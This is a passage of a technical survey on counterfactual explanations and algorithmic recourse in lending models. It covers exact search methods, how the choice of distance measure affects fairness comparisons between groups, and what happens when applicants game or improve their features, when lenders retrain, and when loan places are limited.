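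Tree-based models suit exact search because their output can change only at a limited number of values. If a model's trees split income only at €30,000, €45,000 and €52,000, the search has to consider four ranges instead of every possible income, because all incomes within a range have the same effect. The nearest point in any range is either the applicant's own income or an edge of the range. *Optimal Counterfactual Explanations in Tree Ensembles* expresses these choices as a mixed-integer programme, an optimisation problem in which some quantities must be whole numbers, and presents this as a remedy for searches that give the same person different answers depending on where the search starts.

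Exact solvers are now fast enough for many practical uses. Khouna and colleagues tested several on ten datasets and three kinds of tree-based model, each with 100 trees. Two of the solvers found the optimum and proved it was optimal in more than 99 percent of cases within the 15-minute limit. For random forests whose trees contribute scores instead of single votes, the faster of the two had median times between 1.4 and 11.6 seconds, depending on the dataset.

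Khouna, Ferry and Vidal (2026), in *Counterfactual Maps*, reduce the search time to milliseconds by doing most of the computation in advance. They divide all possible cases into boxes within which the model's decision never changes, and group nearby boxes inside larger ones. If the search has already found a counterfactual at a distance of 1.2, it can skip any larger box whose nearest point is 1.5 away, along with everything inside it. Preparing the boxes takes longer than the search, and in the worst case their number grows exponentially with the depth of the model.

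### What a proof of optimality leaves open

The proof applies only to the distance the provider has chosen. Suppose the lender counts removing a month from the repayment period as five times as hard as adding one, because a shorter period means higher monthly payments. The 33-month period is then at a distance of 15, while the 48-month period is still at 12. An exact search would return 48 months, the same answer as the search that went the wrong way, and prove it optimal.

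Two exact solvers may also return different counterfactuals, because several can be equally near. Khouna and colleagues ran two solvers on the same models with the same distance. On a breast cancer dataset, 22 percent of the counterfactuals from one solver were plausible, compared with 26 percent from the other. The most likely explanation is that the solvers returned different counterfactuals when several tied for nearest.

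The nearest counterfactual may not be realistic either. Without a plausibility requirement, between 18 and 96 percent of the faster solver's counterfactuals were plausible, depending on the dataset. When Khouna and colleagues allowed only cases that an outlier detector accepted, all the counterfactuals passed, and median times rose to between 9 and 43 seconds. The proof then covered only those cases.

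Finding the nearest change exactly also leaves no margin for error, because that change takes a person only just to the decision boundary. Dominguez-Olmedo, Karimi and Schölkopf prove in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse* that, under common assumptions, an arbitrarily small change in the person's data can make this minimal recourse invalid.

### When exact search becomes too hard

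Artelt, Olsen and Tierney (2026), in *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI*, survey how the time needed to find the nearest counterfactual grows with the size of the problem. Some methods keep this growth manageable for single linear classifiers, single decision trees and monotonic models, in which raising a feature can never make the outcome worse. For common neural networks and for ensembles, which combine several models, the problem is NP-hard, so no method can solve every case in a manageable time unless P = NP, which most computer scientists believe is false.

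Approximating the nearest change is also hard. The survey cites an earlier proof that, for a common type of neural network with n neurons, no fast method can guarantee a distance within a factor of about ln n of the minimum, again unless P = NP. The networks of Slack and colleagues have 800 hidden neurons, for which ln n is about 6.7. The theorem concerns the worst cases as networks grow, so it doesn't imply that any particular network must produce an error this large.

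In their survey, Artelt and colleagues add a stronger result about the total that Wachter and colleagues minimise. For networks with yes/no features, no fast method can guarantee a total within even an exponentially large factor of the best one. This would usually matter less to a lender that already has accepted customers. If 20 yes/no features describe each person and the distance counts changes, every accepted customer is at most 20 changes away from an applicant, and the nearest counterfactual is at least one change away. Any accepted customer is therefore within a factor of 20 of the minimum distance, though advice to make 20 changes is of little use when one would be enough.

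The survey lists tree ensembles among the models that are hard in the worst case, yet exact solvers handled almost all the cases in the tests on 100 trees. There is much less evidence for neural networks. The networks that Karimi and colleagues searched exactly had two hidden layers of 10 neurons each, while the networks Slack and colleagues used had four layers of 200. Most of the hardness results assume features with a limited set of values, so the difficulty of the problem for continuous features such as income is largely unknown.

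An outsider who can only submit cases to the model and see its decisions may also need many queries to find the nearest counterfactual. With 100 yes/no features and a nearest counterfactual three changes away, trying every combination of up to three changes would take 166,750 queries. *A query-optimal algorithm for finding counterfactuals* (Blanc, Koch and colleagues, 2022) gives a method for monotone models that can need far fewer. The number depends mainly on the distance to the nearest counterfactual and on the model's sensitivity, roughly the number of single changes that can each flip a decision. The paper also proves that no method can do substantially better, so even for monotone models the number of queries can grow exponentially with the distance.

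In their survey, Artelt and colleagues suggest that a reasonably good counterfactual, rather than the nearest one, could be enough for many applications. If the nearest one is required, they argue, the provider may have to rule out some types of model. A lender that had to prove its counterfactuals were the nearest possible could use a linear scorecard or a tree ensemble small enough for an exact solver, but it might have to give up a large neural network even if the network predicted defaults better.

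## How the distance affects judgements of fair recourse

A lender that finds the nearest counterfactual for every applicant may still ask much more of one group than of another. Recourse disparity measures this as the difference between groups in the average effort recourse requires, counting only the people the model refused. Researchers usually measure that effort as each person's distance to their nearest counterfactual, so the choice of distance affects judgements about disparity.

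Equal approval rates don't guarantee equal recourse. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, list statistical parity among the standard tests of fair decisions. A model passes if it approves the same share of each group. Von Kügelgen, Karimi and colleagues (2022), in *On the Fairness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse*, give an example of a model that passes this test but has a large recourse disparity. A bank approves a credit card for anyone whose income is above a threshold. The average income in both groups equals the threshold, but the standard deviation is 1 in one group and 2 in the other. The bank approves half of each group. The people it refuses fall short by 0.8 on average in the first group and 1.6 in the second, so the second group needs raises twice as large.

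Groups can also have equal recourse but different refusal rates. If a bank refused 10 percent of one group and 60 percent of another, and everyone it refused was €5,000 short of what it required, there would be no recourse disparity.

Researchers disagree about what a disparity between groups proves. Von Kügelgen and colleagues argue that equal opportunity is violated when members of one group must work harder than similar people in another to reach the same goal. In *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions*, Fang, Chen and Ansell (2026) point out that one group's refused applicants may be further from approval because they are less likely to repay. Fang and colleagues therefore treat a disparity as a reason to look for a less burdensome model that predicts about as well.

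### From similar applicants to causal twins

Von Kügelgen and colleagues trace the idea back to Ustun and colleagues, who compared the options a model left open to otherwise similar men and women. Differences in income or savings can't explain the result of such a comparison. But we can't learn much from it about the groups as a whole, because the typical man and the typical woman whom a lender refuses may not be similar.

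In *Equalizing Recourse across Groups*, Gupta, Nokhiz and colleagues (2019) proposed that the average distance to the decision boundary should be the same for the refused members of every group, and they trained models to meet this requirement. They regard recourse as a good in its own right, separate from non-discrimination, and worry about systems that offer one group only token recourse. They don't claim that everyone must have recourse, and they reject the objection that equalising it lowers the bar for disadvantaged groups.

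Von Kügelgen and colleagues still compare averages, but replace the distance with the effort of the actions a person would have to take, using a causal model to work out what else those actions would change. They also propose a stricter criterion for individuals. Recourse is fair to a person if it would have taken the same effort for their "counterfactual twin", the person a causal model predicts they would have been as a member of the other group.

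They argue for the stricter criterion because unfairness to different individuals can cancel out in an average. Suppose a model approves everyone with a certain qualification, and half of each group has it. The average cost of recourse is then the same in both groups. But suppose also that everyone who lacks the qualification would have had it as a member of the other group, and everyone who has it would have lacked it. The model would then have approved every person it refuses if they had belonged to the other group.

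Meeting the individual criterion doesn't ensure equal averages either. On one simulated dataset, the groups' average causal costs differed by 0.40 under an ordinary model and by 0.58 under a model that treated every person exactly like their twin. The second model was as accurate as the first, but it relied on background variables that nobody can observe in real data. Without those variables, treating twins alike cut accuracy from 86.5 to 65.5 percent.

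The same researchers also examined the Adult census data, where the choice of measure changed which two groups had the largest gap between them. They took ten people with negative predictions from each of eight groups defined by sex, age and nationality. The largest gap in distance was between older American men and older non-American women, while the largest gap in causal cost was between older American women and older non-American women. An auditor who used only causal cost might conclude that the main problem was nationality and overlook sex.

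The largest difference in cost between a person and a twin in this study also depends heavily on units. An older non-American woman who worked 25 hours a week would have needed to work 92, at a cost of 67.0. Her twin, an older American man, would have needed a professional degree, at a cost of 5.5. The cost of 67.0 is the number of extra hours, so the calculation seems to have used raw units, which treat getting a professional degree as about as hard as working five or six more hours a week. Dividing each change by the spread of its feature would shrink the difference and might also change the recommended actions.

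### When every distance gives the same ratio

There is an important case in which the choice of distance cannot change which group is worse off. With a linear model, as shown earlier, the cost of recourse is a person's shortfall divided by the largest rise in the total that one unit of distance can produce. Call that rise D. It depends on the model and the distance but is the same for every applicant, so

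average cost for a group = average shortfall of the group / D

The ratio of the two groups' average costs equals the ratio of their average shortfalls, whichever distance the lender uses, because D cancels. The absolute gap between the average costs is the difference between the average shortfalls, divided by D, so it does depend on the distance.

Take the lender that requires an applicant's income in thousands of euros plus four times their years in the job to be at least 60. Suppose the men it refuses fall short by 12 on average, and the women it refuses by 18.

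| Distance | D | Men | Women | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1, scales of 10 and 2 | 10 | 1.20 | 1.80 | 0.60 | 1.5 |
| L2, scales of 10 and 2 | 12.8 | 0.94 | 1.41 | 0.47 | 1.5 |
| L∞, scales of 10 and 2 | 18 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 1.5 |
| L1, scales of 6 and 2 | 8 | 1.50 | 2.25 | 0.75 | 1.5 |

If a regulator allowed gaps of up to 0.5, this lender would fail under L1 and pass under L2 with the same model and applicants. A limit on the ratio would close that loophole.

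Fang and colleagues derive the same relationship for logistic regression, which has a linear decision boundary, and a weighted version of L2. They also show that if the causal model is linear and the same for both groups, allowing for causal effects divides everyone's cost by one further constant. This changes the gap between the groups' costs but not their ratio.

The result holds only if the same distance measure applies to everyone and everyone can change the same features by any amount. The distance must also double when every change doubles, which rules out some measures in use, such as L0 and squared L2. Under L0, changing one feature is enough for everyone, so everyone's distance is 1 and the disparity is always zero. Under squared L2, if all the men are 12 short and all the women 18, the ratio of the women's distance to the men's rises from 1.5 to 2.25.

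### How a change of scale reverses the verdict

With other kinds of model, the distance can determine which group appears worse off. Suppose a lender approves anyone who earns at least €50,000 or has spent at least six years in their job. The typical refused member of group A earns €42,000 and has one year in the job, while the typical refused member of group B earns €35,000 and has four years.

| Distance | Group A | Group B | Worse off |
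|---|---|---|---|
| Raw L1 | 5 (five more years) | 2 (two more years) | A |
| L1 over MADs of 10 and 2 | 0.8 (€8,000 more) | 1.0 (two more years) | B |
| L1 over MADs of 6 and 2 | 1.33 (€8,000 more) | 1.0 (two more years) | A |

Under raw L1, the distance to recourse is two and a half times as large for group A as for group B. With MADs of 10 for income and 2 for years, the distance is larger for group B. The scale affects the comparison because group A is close to the income requirement and group B is close to the requirement for years. Dividing changes in income by a larger MAD reduces group A's distance and leaves group B's unchanged. If the MAD of years is 2, the two distances are equal when the MAD of income is 8.

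Switching from L1 to L2 or L∞ would change nothing here, because each nearest counterfactual changes only one feature and all three distances give such a change the same value. The reference population matters much more. The MADs of 10 and 6 come from the two small income samples used earlier, one mixed and one of public employees. A lender accused of treating group B unfairly could switch to the public employees' MAD and report that group A was worse off. It would not need a model designed to hide the disparity, like those Slack and colleagues built.

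Rules with an "or" in them are common. A decision tree, for example, tests one feature at a time against a threshold and can approve people through several branches. If two groups tend to be close to different branches, the scales of the features can determine which group appears to have the harder path to approval.

### What a comparison on credit data found

Cavus and Yardimci tested whether disparities depend on the type of model, the search method or efforts to make predictions fairer. Their study covers 3,357 counterfactuals from five datasets, four on credit and one on income. The models were logistic regression, random forests and gradient boosting, which builds decision trees one after another to correct earlier errors. The study used three search methods. What-If returns the nearest real case with the desired outcome. NICE starts from such a case and is designed to keep the number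 of changes small. MOC evolves a set of candidates that offer different compromises between closeness, sparsity and other aims.

The disparity in proximity differed significantly between search methods but not between types of model. It was close to zero with MOC on all five datasets. Cavus and Yardimci conclude that MOC is the fairest of the three search methods, but their measure of disparity favours it.

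MOC returns many counterfactuals per person. The researchers kept the one with the smallest Gower distance, then used the same distance to measure disparity. This selection keeps MOC's distances short for everyone, which also tends to make the absolute gap between groups small. For example, halving every distance would halve the gap without changing the ratio between the groups' distances. Part of MOC's advantage may therefore come from finding closer counterfactuals for everyone. However, MOC also had almost no disparity in the number of features changed, which selecting by Gower distance does not directly control.

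The researchers also set the disparity to zero whenever the disadvantaged group had the lower average cost. A method that gave the privileged group far higher costs would therefore get a perfect score. The rule also makes random variation look like unfairness. If the measured gap is 0.02 in one test and −0.02 in another, the average is zero before the adjustment and 0.01 after it. If there were no real disparity and chance gave the measured gaps a standard deviation of 0.02, the adjusted average would be about 0.008, close to the 0.0076 that the study reports before any attempt to make the predictions fairer. Methods whose results vary more would look less fair for the same reason.

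Such variation is likely in samples this small. The researchers examined at most 50 refused people per group for each model, and the German Credit data had only 14 from the disadvantaged group and 22 from the other.

The study's p-values may also be too low. The study uses the Friedman test, which ranks the search methods within each dataset and checks whether the rankings agree. With three methods and five datasets, the test statistic cannot exceed 10, but the paper reports 11.09 for one measure. The researchers must have ranked the methods within smaller units, perhaps each combination of dataset and model. Units from the same dataset share much of their data, so they provide less independent evidence than the test assumes.

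Making predictions fairer did not reliably make recourse fairer. The researchers adjusted the training data in three ways. One was reweighting, which gives more weight to combinations of group and outcome that are rare in the data. On one credit dataset, a logistic regression had approved creditworthy members of the two groups at rates that differed by a third, and reweighting made those rates equal. Across all the datasets, however, reweighting raised the average gap in proximity from 0.0076 to 0.0121, and resampling the groups to equal size raised it to 0.0125.

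These increases are small. Gower distance averages over all features, so with 20 features, the rise of 0.0045 from reweighting equals a change in one feature of about a tenth of its range. Even so, the increases show that a lender can't assume recourse has become fairer just because approvals have.

Cavus and Yardimci recommend a third adjustment, which duplicates or removes cases near the decision boundary. It lowered the average disparity in how many features people had to change and in how far past the approval threshold the counterfactuals went. But the differences between the adjustments were not statistically significant on either measure (p = 0.71 and 0.58).

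### The costs of making average recourse equal

Gupta and colleagues report that their method equalised recourse while maintaining accuracy. Von Kügelgen and colleagues obtained mixed results with it. On simulated data with a curved boundary, accuracy fell only from 90.8 to 90.1 percent, but on similar data with a linear boundary it fell from 86.5 to 68.1 percent.

Equalising distances can also change how people must alter their features to be approved. Bell, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *Fairness in Algorithmic Recourse Through the Lens of Substantive Equality of Opportunity*, simulated the method of Gupta and colleagues over time. In one run, people at first had to increase one of two features to be approved, but fifteen steps later they had to decrease both. If the features had been income and savings, people would have ended up having to lower both to be approved.

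In the credit card example, where one group's incomes vary more, no threshold removes the disparity unless the bank approves everyone or no one. Von Kügelgen and colleagues therefore consider changing people's circumstances instead of the model. Suppose the state pays 1.5 to every member of the high-variance group whose income is more than 1.5 below the threshold. Nobody crosses the threshold, but the group's average shortfall falls from 1.6 to about 0.9, compared with 0.8 in the other group. Measuring distance by missing income treats a euro as equally hard for everyone to earn. The public also pays for the remedy, although the bank's rule creates the need for it.

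### Counting the people whom the average leaves out

More recent remedies address the objection that an average over refused people leaves out too much. In *Revisiting (Un)Fairness in Recourse by Minimizing Worst-Case Social Burden*, Barrainkua, De Toni and colleagues (2026) imagine a model that refuses 100 people from one group and 1,000 from another of equal size. If the average cost of recourse is the same for the refused people in both groups, the usual measure shows no disparity, although ten times as many people in the second group need recourse. They propose multiplying the average cost by the share of the group that the model refuses.

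They also separate people who deserved approval from those who did not. The "social burden" of a group is

average cost for wrongly refused people × share of deserving people whom the model refuses

This quantity is zero if the model approves everyone who deserves approval. A lender would struggle to calculate it, because lenders never find out whether the people they refused would have repaid.

Barrainkua and colleagues want to lower the burden on the worst-off group rather than narrow the gap between groups, because a lender could close the gap by making recourse harder for the better-off group. Their method, MISOB, retrains the model several times, giving extra weight to deserving people for whom recourse would be hard. It doesn't need data on anyone's race or gender.

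On the Adult data, with race as the protected attribute and the search method of Wachter and colleagues, MISOB cut the higher of the groups' burdens from 1.28 to 0.79. Accuracy rose from 81 to 82 percent, but the gap between the groups' burdens grew from 0.01 to 0.16. An auditor who looked only at the gap would conclude that MISOB had made recourse less fair, even though it reduced the burden on every group.

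MISOB uses L2 distance as the cost, and this choice can affect whom it helps. In the example with groups A and B, suppose the training data contained one typical member of each group, both wrongly refused. With the settings used in the experiments and raw L1 as the cost, MISOB would give A a weight of 1.43 and B a weight of 1.17. With L1 divided by MADs of 10 and 2, B would get the larger weight, at 1.33 to A's 1.27. If the model were linear and the features could change freely, the weights would not depend on the distance, because each person's share of the total burden would equal their share of the total shortfall. The main experiments used a neural network, for which the weights can depend on the distance.

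### People with no recourse at all

*Realizing the Promises of Algorithmic Recourse through Reliability, Accessibility, and Fairness Principles* (Boxer and Neill, 2025) focuses on people who have no recourse. This can happen when a model relies heavily on features that nobody can change, such as place of birth, or when the necessary changes are unrealistic. The usual average of recourse cost omits these people because their cost is not finite. A group can therefore appear to have easier recourse because the members who found it hardest have lost it altogether.

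Boxer and Neill found this problem in models trained to equalise average costs. Using data on law students, they compared Black and white students predicted to perform below average. The share with any recourse differed between the two groups by 51 percentage points in an ordinary model and by 93 points in a model trained to equalise costs.

They instead give everyone a burden between 0 and 1. It is 0 for people the model approves and 1 for people with no recourse. For someone with recourse at cost c, it is

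(e^(c/λ) − 1) / (e^(c/λ) + 1)

with λ = 0.1 in their experiments. Their training method reduces prediction errors and the average burden together. It also reduces the extra burden that people bear compared with their causal twins, and the difference between groups in that extra burden.

On the law school data, every refused student then had recourse, and the gap in the average cost of recourse fell from 0.298 under the ordinary model to 0.018. The average of the wrongful refusal and wrongful approval rates rose from 41.4 to 45.0 percent. Random guessing would give 50 percent, so the resulting model could barely distinguish students who should be approved from those who should be refused.

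Boxer and Neill calculate cost by dividing each change by the feature's range and averaging over the features that people can change, so one extreme value can alter how bad difficult recourse looks compared with no recourse. The loan applicant needs €12,000 more income, and the features she can change are income and years in the job. If incomes in the data span €67,000, her burden is 0.42. If the highest earner made €60,000 instead of €95,000, the range would be €32,000 and her burden 0.73. A person with no recourse would have a burden of 1 in both cases. The choice of range therefore affects whether training concentrates on making her recourse easier or on giving recourse to someone who has none.

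### Equalising effort in mortgage lending

Fang and colleagues include the lender's finances in the comparison. They used 9,195 US mortgages from 2018. All the borrowers had received loans, but the study treated those whom a model rated as high risk as refused applicants. Women and men defaulted at almost the same rate, about 7 percent. Even when a model approved women and men at nearly equal rates, the women it refused were further from approval than the men it refused.

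The size of this difference is uncertain. The two groups' distributions of effort differed by 12.5 percentage points at their widest point, averaged over five runs, with a standard deviation of 9.3 points. The researchers then retrained the model with a penalty for unequal average effort. The strongest penalty reduced the gap by 60 percent and lowered accuracy from 71.9 to 70.6 percent. A version that took causal effects into account reduced the gap by more than 90 percent but increased expected losses from defaults.

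Interest revenue per approved applicant fell by about 6 percent in the first version. Fang and colleagues suggest that the model had become stricter with borderline applicants. Equalising effort may therefore have raised the standard for approval in this case, contrary to the old objection that it lowers the standard.

The cost function in these tests treats a one-standard-deviation change as the same effort for every feature the borrower may change directly, so about 50 points of credit score count the same as 9.5 points of debt-to-income ratio. Other weights would not reverse the finding that women need more effort, because the model is a logistic regression and the calculation ignores limits on the changes. But they could alter how much of the gap retraining appears to remove, since the retrained model has a different D.

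The advice to individuals depends much more on the weights. Fang and colleagues list five plans for one refused applicant who earns $92,000, all of which include adding a co-borrower. One plan requires about $7,000 more income and 14 more points of credit score. Another requires $99,000 more income, 6 more points and a larger cut in the debt ratio. The calculated efforts for these two plans are 0.1587 and 0.1602, a difference of less than 1 percent. Few applicants would consider doubling their income almost as easy as the first plan. The researchers say a lender could base the weights on expert judgement or data on what borrowers achieve, or let applicants choose their own.

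None of these remedies was tested with costs obtained from the groups it is meant to help. Barrainkua and colleagues point out that staying in work for another 24 months is harder for people in insecure jobs, and Boxer and Neill acknowledge that a single cost function for everyone could favour some groups. They suggest learning costs from surveys or letting people choose among several recommendations. Without such information, equalising recourse may leave much of the difference in effort. If every change is twice as hard for women as for men, a model that makes their average distances equal still requires twice the effort from women.

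## What happens when applicants act on the explanation

Recourse costs measure how much applicants must change to get approved, but not whether the change makes them more likely to repay. Researchers call a change an improvement if it makes repayment more likely, and gaming if it only raises the score.

Suppose the lender's model also adds six points for each credit card a person holds, because people with more cards repaid more often in the past. Banks tend to offer cards to people who already pay their bills, so holding cards is a result of being creditworthy, not a cause of it. The applicant with an income of €40,000 and two years in her job has no cards, so she still scores 48 and needs 12 more points. The table uses L1 over MAD, with a MAD of 2 for cards.

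| Change | Distance | Likelier to repay? |
|---|---|---|
| 2 credit cards | 1.0 | No |
| €12,000 more income | 1.2 | Yes |
| 3 more years in the job | 1.5 | Probably |

In the nearest counterfactual, she has two more credit cards, which she could get and never use. If the MAD of cards were 1.5, that change would be at a distance of 1.33, and the lender would tell her to raise her income instead because that change would be nearer. Whether the lender recommends gaming or improvement therefore depends on how much the number of cards varies in the reference population, which has nothing to do with how cards affect repayment.

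*The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) mentions a similar trick, opening dummy credit card accounts to raise a credit score. The word "gaming" suggests bad intent, but the applicant may be following the lender's advice in good faith. For this reason, *The Risks of Recourse in Binary Classification* (Fokkema, Garreau and van Erven, 2024) instead uses "defiant" for cases where the person's chance of repaying doesn't change as the model would predict.

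### Nearest counterfactuals and adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a model get it wrong, such as a photograph with faint noise added so that a classifier misidentifies it. Leemann, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2024) show in *Towards Non-Adversarial Algorithmic Recourse* that common methods for finding adversarial examples and counterfactuals solve versions of the same problem. Both look for the changed input that minimises the sum of its distance from the original and a penalty for missing the wanted output, the same sum that Wachter and colleagues minimise.

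Leemann and colleagues, following earlier work by Freiesleben, call a counterfactual adversarial if the model's new decision is wrong. For example, the counterfactual in which the applicant has two unused credit cards is adversarial if the model approves her but she would not repay. The formula can't separate adversarial counterfactuals from others because it doesn't include the correct decision.

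Wachter and colleagues argued that research on adversarial examples did not use appropriate distance functions, which suggests that a better distance would keep counterfactuals from being adversarial. Leemann and colleagues tested this on four datasets about law school, credit and criminal defendants. They imagined a bank where experts make the final decision, so advice is useful only if both the experts and the model accept the result. They simulated the experts with a majority vote among the five most similar past cases, measuring similarity on a subset of the features. If the simulated experts rejected a counterfactual, the simulated applicant went 10 percent further in the same direction and tried again.

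Changing the cost function had only a small effect. The best weighting made the counterfactuals slightly less adversarial for most methods, but on the law school data the differences were not statistically significant. The worst results came from giving a low weight to changes in features that hardly affect the model's output.

The quality of the model mattered more. The researchers flipped a quarter of the training labels at random, which lowered accuracy by only 1.5 to 5 percent, yet applicants then needed more attempts to convince the experts. Training a model to resist adversarial examples also helped, substantially on the law school data and less elsewhere. All three attack methods tested were often better than Wachter and colleagues' search at finding changes that convinced the experts. They also made larger changes, and a search that stops at the first point across the boundary leaves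 little margin for error in the model.

Cost functions can still matter despite these results. The experiment took its weightings from the model, on the assumption that features with a strong influence on the model's output are probably relevant to the true outcome. This assumption fails in the credit card example, where cards have the largest weight per unit but don't affect repayment. A lender that knew this could assign cards a prohibitive cost, which would change the advice.

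### Why recourse can lead to more wrong decisions

Advice that brings real improvement can still increase the number of wrong decisions. Fokkema and colleagues consider a model that makes as few errors as possible, where lending to someone who defaults and refusing someone who would have repaid count as equally bad. Such a model approves everyone with at least a 50 percent chance of repaying. At its decision boundary the chance is exactly 50 percent, so about half of its decisions there are wrong. The nearest counterfactual moves people to this boundary from places where the model is wrong less often.

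Suppose 1,000 people apply and the lender approves 500, of whom 90 percent repay. Of the 500 it refuses, 10 percent would have repaid. All 500 refused applicants then follow the advice in their explanations exactly and reapply, and the lender approves them. Their chance of repaying rises to 50 percent if they improve, but stays at 10 percent if they have only gamed the score.

| | Before recourse | After improvement | After gaming |
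|---|---|---|---|
| Loans repaid | 450 | 700 | 500 |
| Loans in default | 50 | 300 | 500 |
| Refused, but would have repaid | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Share of wrong decisions | 10% | 30% | 50% |

Fokkema and colleagues get similar figures from a model of two groups with overlapping bell-shaped distributions. The error rate rises from about 12 percent to 31 percent when applicants improve and to 50 percent when they game the model. They also prove that the error rate of the best possible model always rises if anyone it refuses takes recourse, provided that larger changes are harder to make.

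They call recourse harmful whenever it raises the error rate, but that definition of harm is debatable. After improvement, 250 more people in the example repay a loan and 250 more default. If a default loses the lender as much as a repaid loan earns it, its profit stays at 400 (450 − 50 before, 700 − 300 after). If a default loses the lender more than that, the lender should require a higher chance of repayment, and it would again break even on average on people at the new boundary. The 250 additional borrowers who default may still be worse off than if the lender had refused them. After gaming, the lender's profit falls from 400 to zero, so the case against recourse is much stronger when applicants game the classifier.

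When a model is good but not optimal, the effect of recourse on errors depends on whether most of the refused people who take it would have repaid. If so, moving them across the boundary can correct more mistakes than it causes. In tests on US census data, the error rate rose in 28 of 30 combinations of model and search method. With the search of Wachter and colleagues, it rose from 21 to 30 percent for logistic regression but fell from 15 to 5 percent for gradient-boosted trees. The researchers could not observe what people would have done after recourse, so they estimated it with a separate model and assumed that everyone improved.

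A provider that expects applicants to follow its advice can cancel the effect by raising its threshold. If a lender knows that everyone up to 12 points short will make up the difference, it can require 72 points instead of 60. The same people get loans as before, but those who start between 60 and 72 must first raise their scores to 72. Fokkema and colleagues show that if applicants only game the score, the error rate returns to what it was without recourse, and their effort achieves nothing. If applicants actually improve, the error rate can fall below that level, because some borrowers had to become safer to get the same loan.

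### When the lender retrains its model

Lenders retrain their models on new data, which include people who followed earlier advice. If many applicants get cards they don't use, the number of cards stops predicting repayment. Suppose the retrained model gives one point per card instead of six and is otherwise unchanged. The applicant who got two cards to reach 60 points now has 50, and the lender refuses her again.

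*Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) calls advice performatively valid if the best model that the provider could train on the new data would still approve everyone whom the old model would have approved after following the advice, however many followers the data contain. For example, a company that screens applicants for software jobs could advise a rejected applicant to earn a master's degree or to be more active on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. A degree teaches skills that the job needs, whereas GitHub activity is a result of being a keen programmer, and applicants can fake it with software that submits trivial changes every day.

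König and colleagues prove that, if no hidden factor influences several of the variables at once, advice can invalidate itself in only two ways. The advice may be to change effects of the outcome, such as GitHub activity. Or the provider may use such effects to decide whom to refuse or what to advise, even if it advises people to change only causes.

A hypothetical hiring case illustrates the latter problem, which is harder to see. Half of all applicants have a degree, and 55 percent of those are qualified. The company invites anyone whose chance of being qualified is at least 50 percent, so it invites everyone with a degree. Among applicants without a degree, GitHub activity shows exactly who is qualified, and the company refuses the rest. The refused applicants are the worst at working independently, a trait the company can't observe. If they all get degrees, only 18 percent of them become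 qualified.

Now suppose the company retrains the model on 1,000 people, 200 of whom followed the advice and got a degree. Of the other 800, 400 have a degree, and 220 of those are qualified. About 36 of the 200 followers are qualified. In total, about 256 of the 600 people with a degree are qualified, or 43 percent, so the new model rejects everyone with a degree, including people who had one all along.

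Advice is certain to survive if neither the model nor the advice uses effects of the outcome at all. This may make the model much less accurate, and whoever writes the explanations may have no say over the model. If the model does use effects, advice that changes only causes still survives in either of two situations:

- The hidden influences on the outcome and its effects are drawn afresh between applications. König and colleagues give the example of a psychiatric patient asking for a day outside, whose risk depends partly on that day's weather.
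- The hidden influences stay the same, but a person's data reveal as much about them after the change as before. This holds, for instance, when each variable is a weighted sum of its causes plus a random term.

Neither condition holds in the hiring example, because independence is a lasting trait and GitHub activity no longer indicates it once a person has a degree.

The researchers also simulated retraining in six settings, one of them based on real data about college grades. A third of the new training data came from people who had followed the advice. In the college setting, the share of these people whom the model accepted fell by nearly 80 percent when the advice came from ordinary counterfactuals. It fell as much with causal recourse, which accounts for how features influence each other but still aims only to change the model's decision. When the advice was restricted to causes, the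 share did not fall in any setting.

The size of the drop depends on the cost function. König and colleagues deliberately chose one that made effects easier to change than causes, so both failing methods recommended changing effects. If causes had been easier to change, the same methods could have given advice that lasted.

Avasarala and colleagues study what happens when a lender retrains repeatedly. Each person weighs the gain in score against the effort, which grows with the square of the change. Their best response is to change each feature in proportion to its total effect on the score, including its effect through other features, divided by how hard it is to change. This doesn't depend on the person's data, so everyone gets the same advice.

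A model is stable if retraining it on the data that results from people's responses gives the same model again. On partly simulated loan data, repeated full retraining soon reached a stable model when people responded weakly to the advice, but the model kept changing when they responded strongly. On records of credit card clients in Taiwan, retraining reached a stable model at every response strength tested. Models that accounted for people's responses predicted better than a model that ignored them, and the advantage grew as the responses became stronger.

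The cost function determined which features people tried to change, but only partly determined which features changed. In one test, the researchers ruled out direct changes to savings, but savings still rose or fell substantially because other features influenced them.

### When there are not enough places

Applicants can follow the advice, improve, and still be refused, even if the lender never retrains its model. Suppose 1,000 people apply and the lender has money for only 400 loans. The 400 best applicants score more than 60, so the lender tells the others how to reach 60. If 200 of them do so, 600 people qualify for 400 loans. The original 400 still have the highest scores, so the other 200 miss out. The nearest counterfactual is particularly bad advice here because it only gets people to the cutoff, which ranks them below everyone who already qualified.

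When the number of loans is fixed, a refused applicant who follows the explanation can get a loan only by ranking above someone who would otherwise have received one. With 400 loans and 600 refused applicants, at most two-thirds of those refused could succeed, and only if they displaced all 400 applicants who would otherwise have been approved.

Jabbari (2026), in *Algorithmic Recourse Under Competition*, tested advice for competing applicants on four real and two synthetic datasets, using Euclidean distance to measure effort. Reaching the old threshold took effort but hardly increased people's chance of acceptance. Higher targets increased it more but required more effort. On Californian income data, with a generous limit on how far people could move, an algorithm that set personal targets got 51.4 percent of refused applicants accepted, at an average distance of 1.11. A single higher target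 for everyone achieved a similar acceptance rate at an average distance of 0.61. Personal targets reached the highest acceptance rates overall, but often required nearly as much effort as the limit allowed.

Jabbari also let the algorithm choose whom to advise, which saved some people from wasted effort but affected groups differently. On the Adult census data, among refused applicants who could reach the old threshold, it advised 83.9 percent of men and 66.7 percent of women. Acceptance rose by 23.1 percentage points for refused men and 11.4 for refused women. The average cost was lower for women (0.161, compared with 0.276 for men), partly because fewer of them received advice. An auditor who compared only average costs could therefore conclude that acceptance was easier for women to achieve.

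With several lenders, applicants can also crowd towards the same one. In *Your Recourse, My Loss?*, Khotanlou, Larson and Karimi (2025) simulated 200 applicants and 15 lenders with 200 places in total. There was often no place for an applicant at the lender whose requirements were nearest to their profile. Even the best possible assignment achieved only 84.1 percent of the ideal total benefit on credit data and 83.2 percent on COMPAS. Moving places to the lenders that applicants could reach most easily closed the gap, and a more modest reallocation closed more than half of it.

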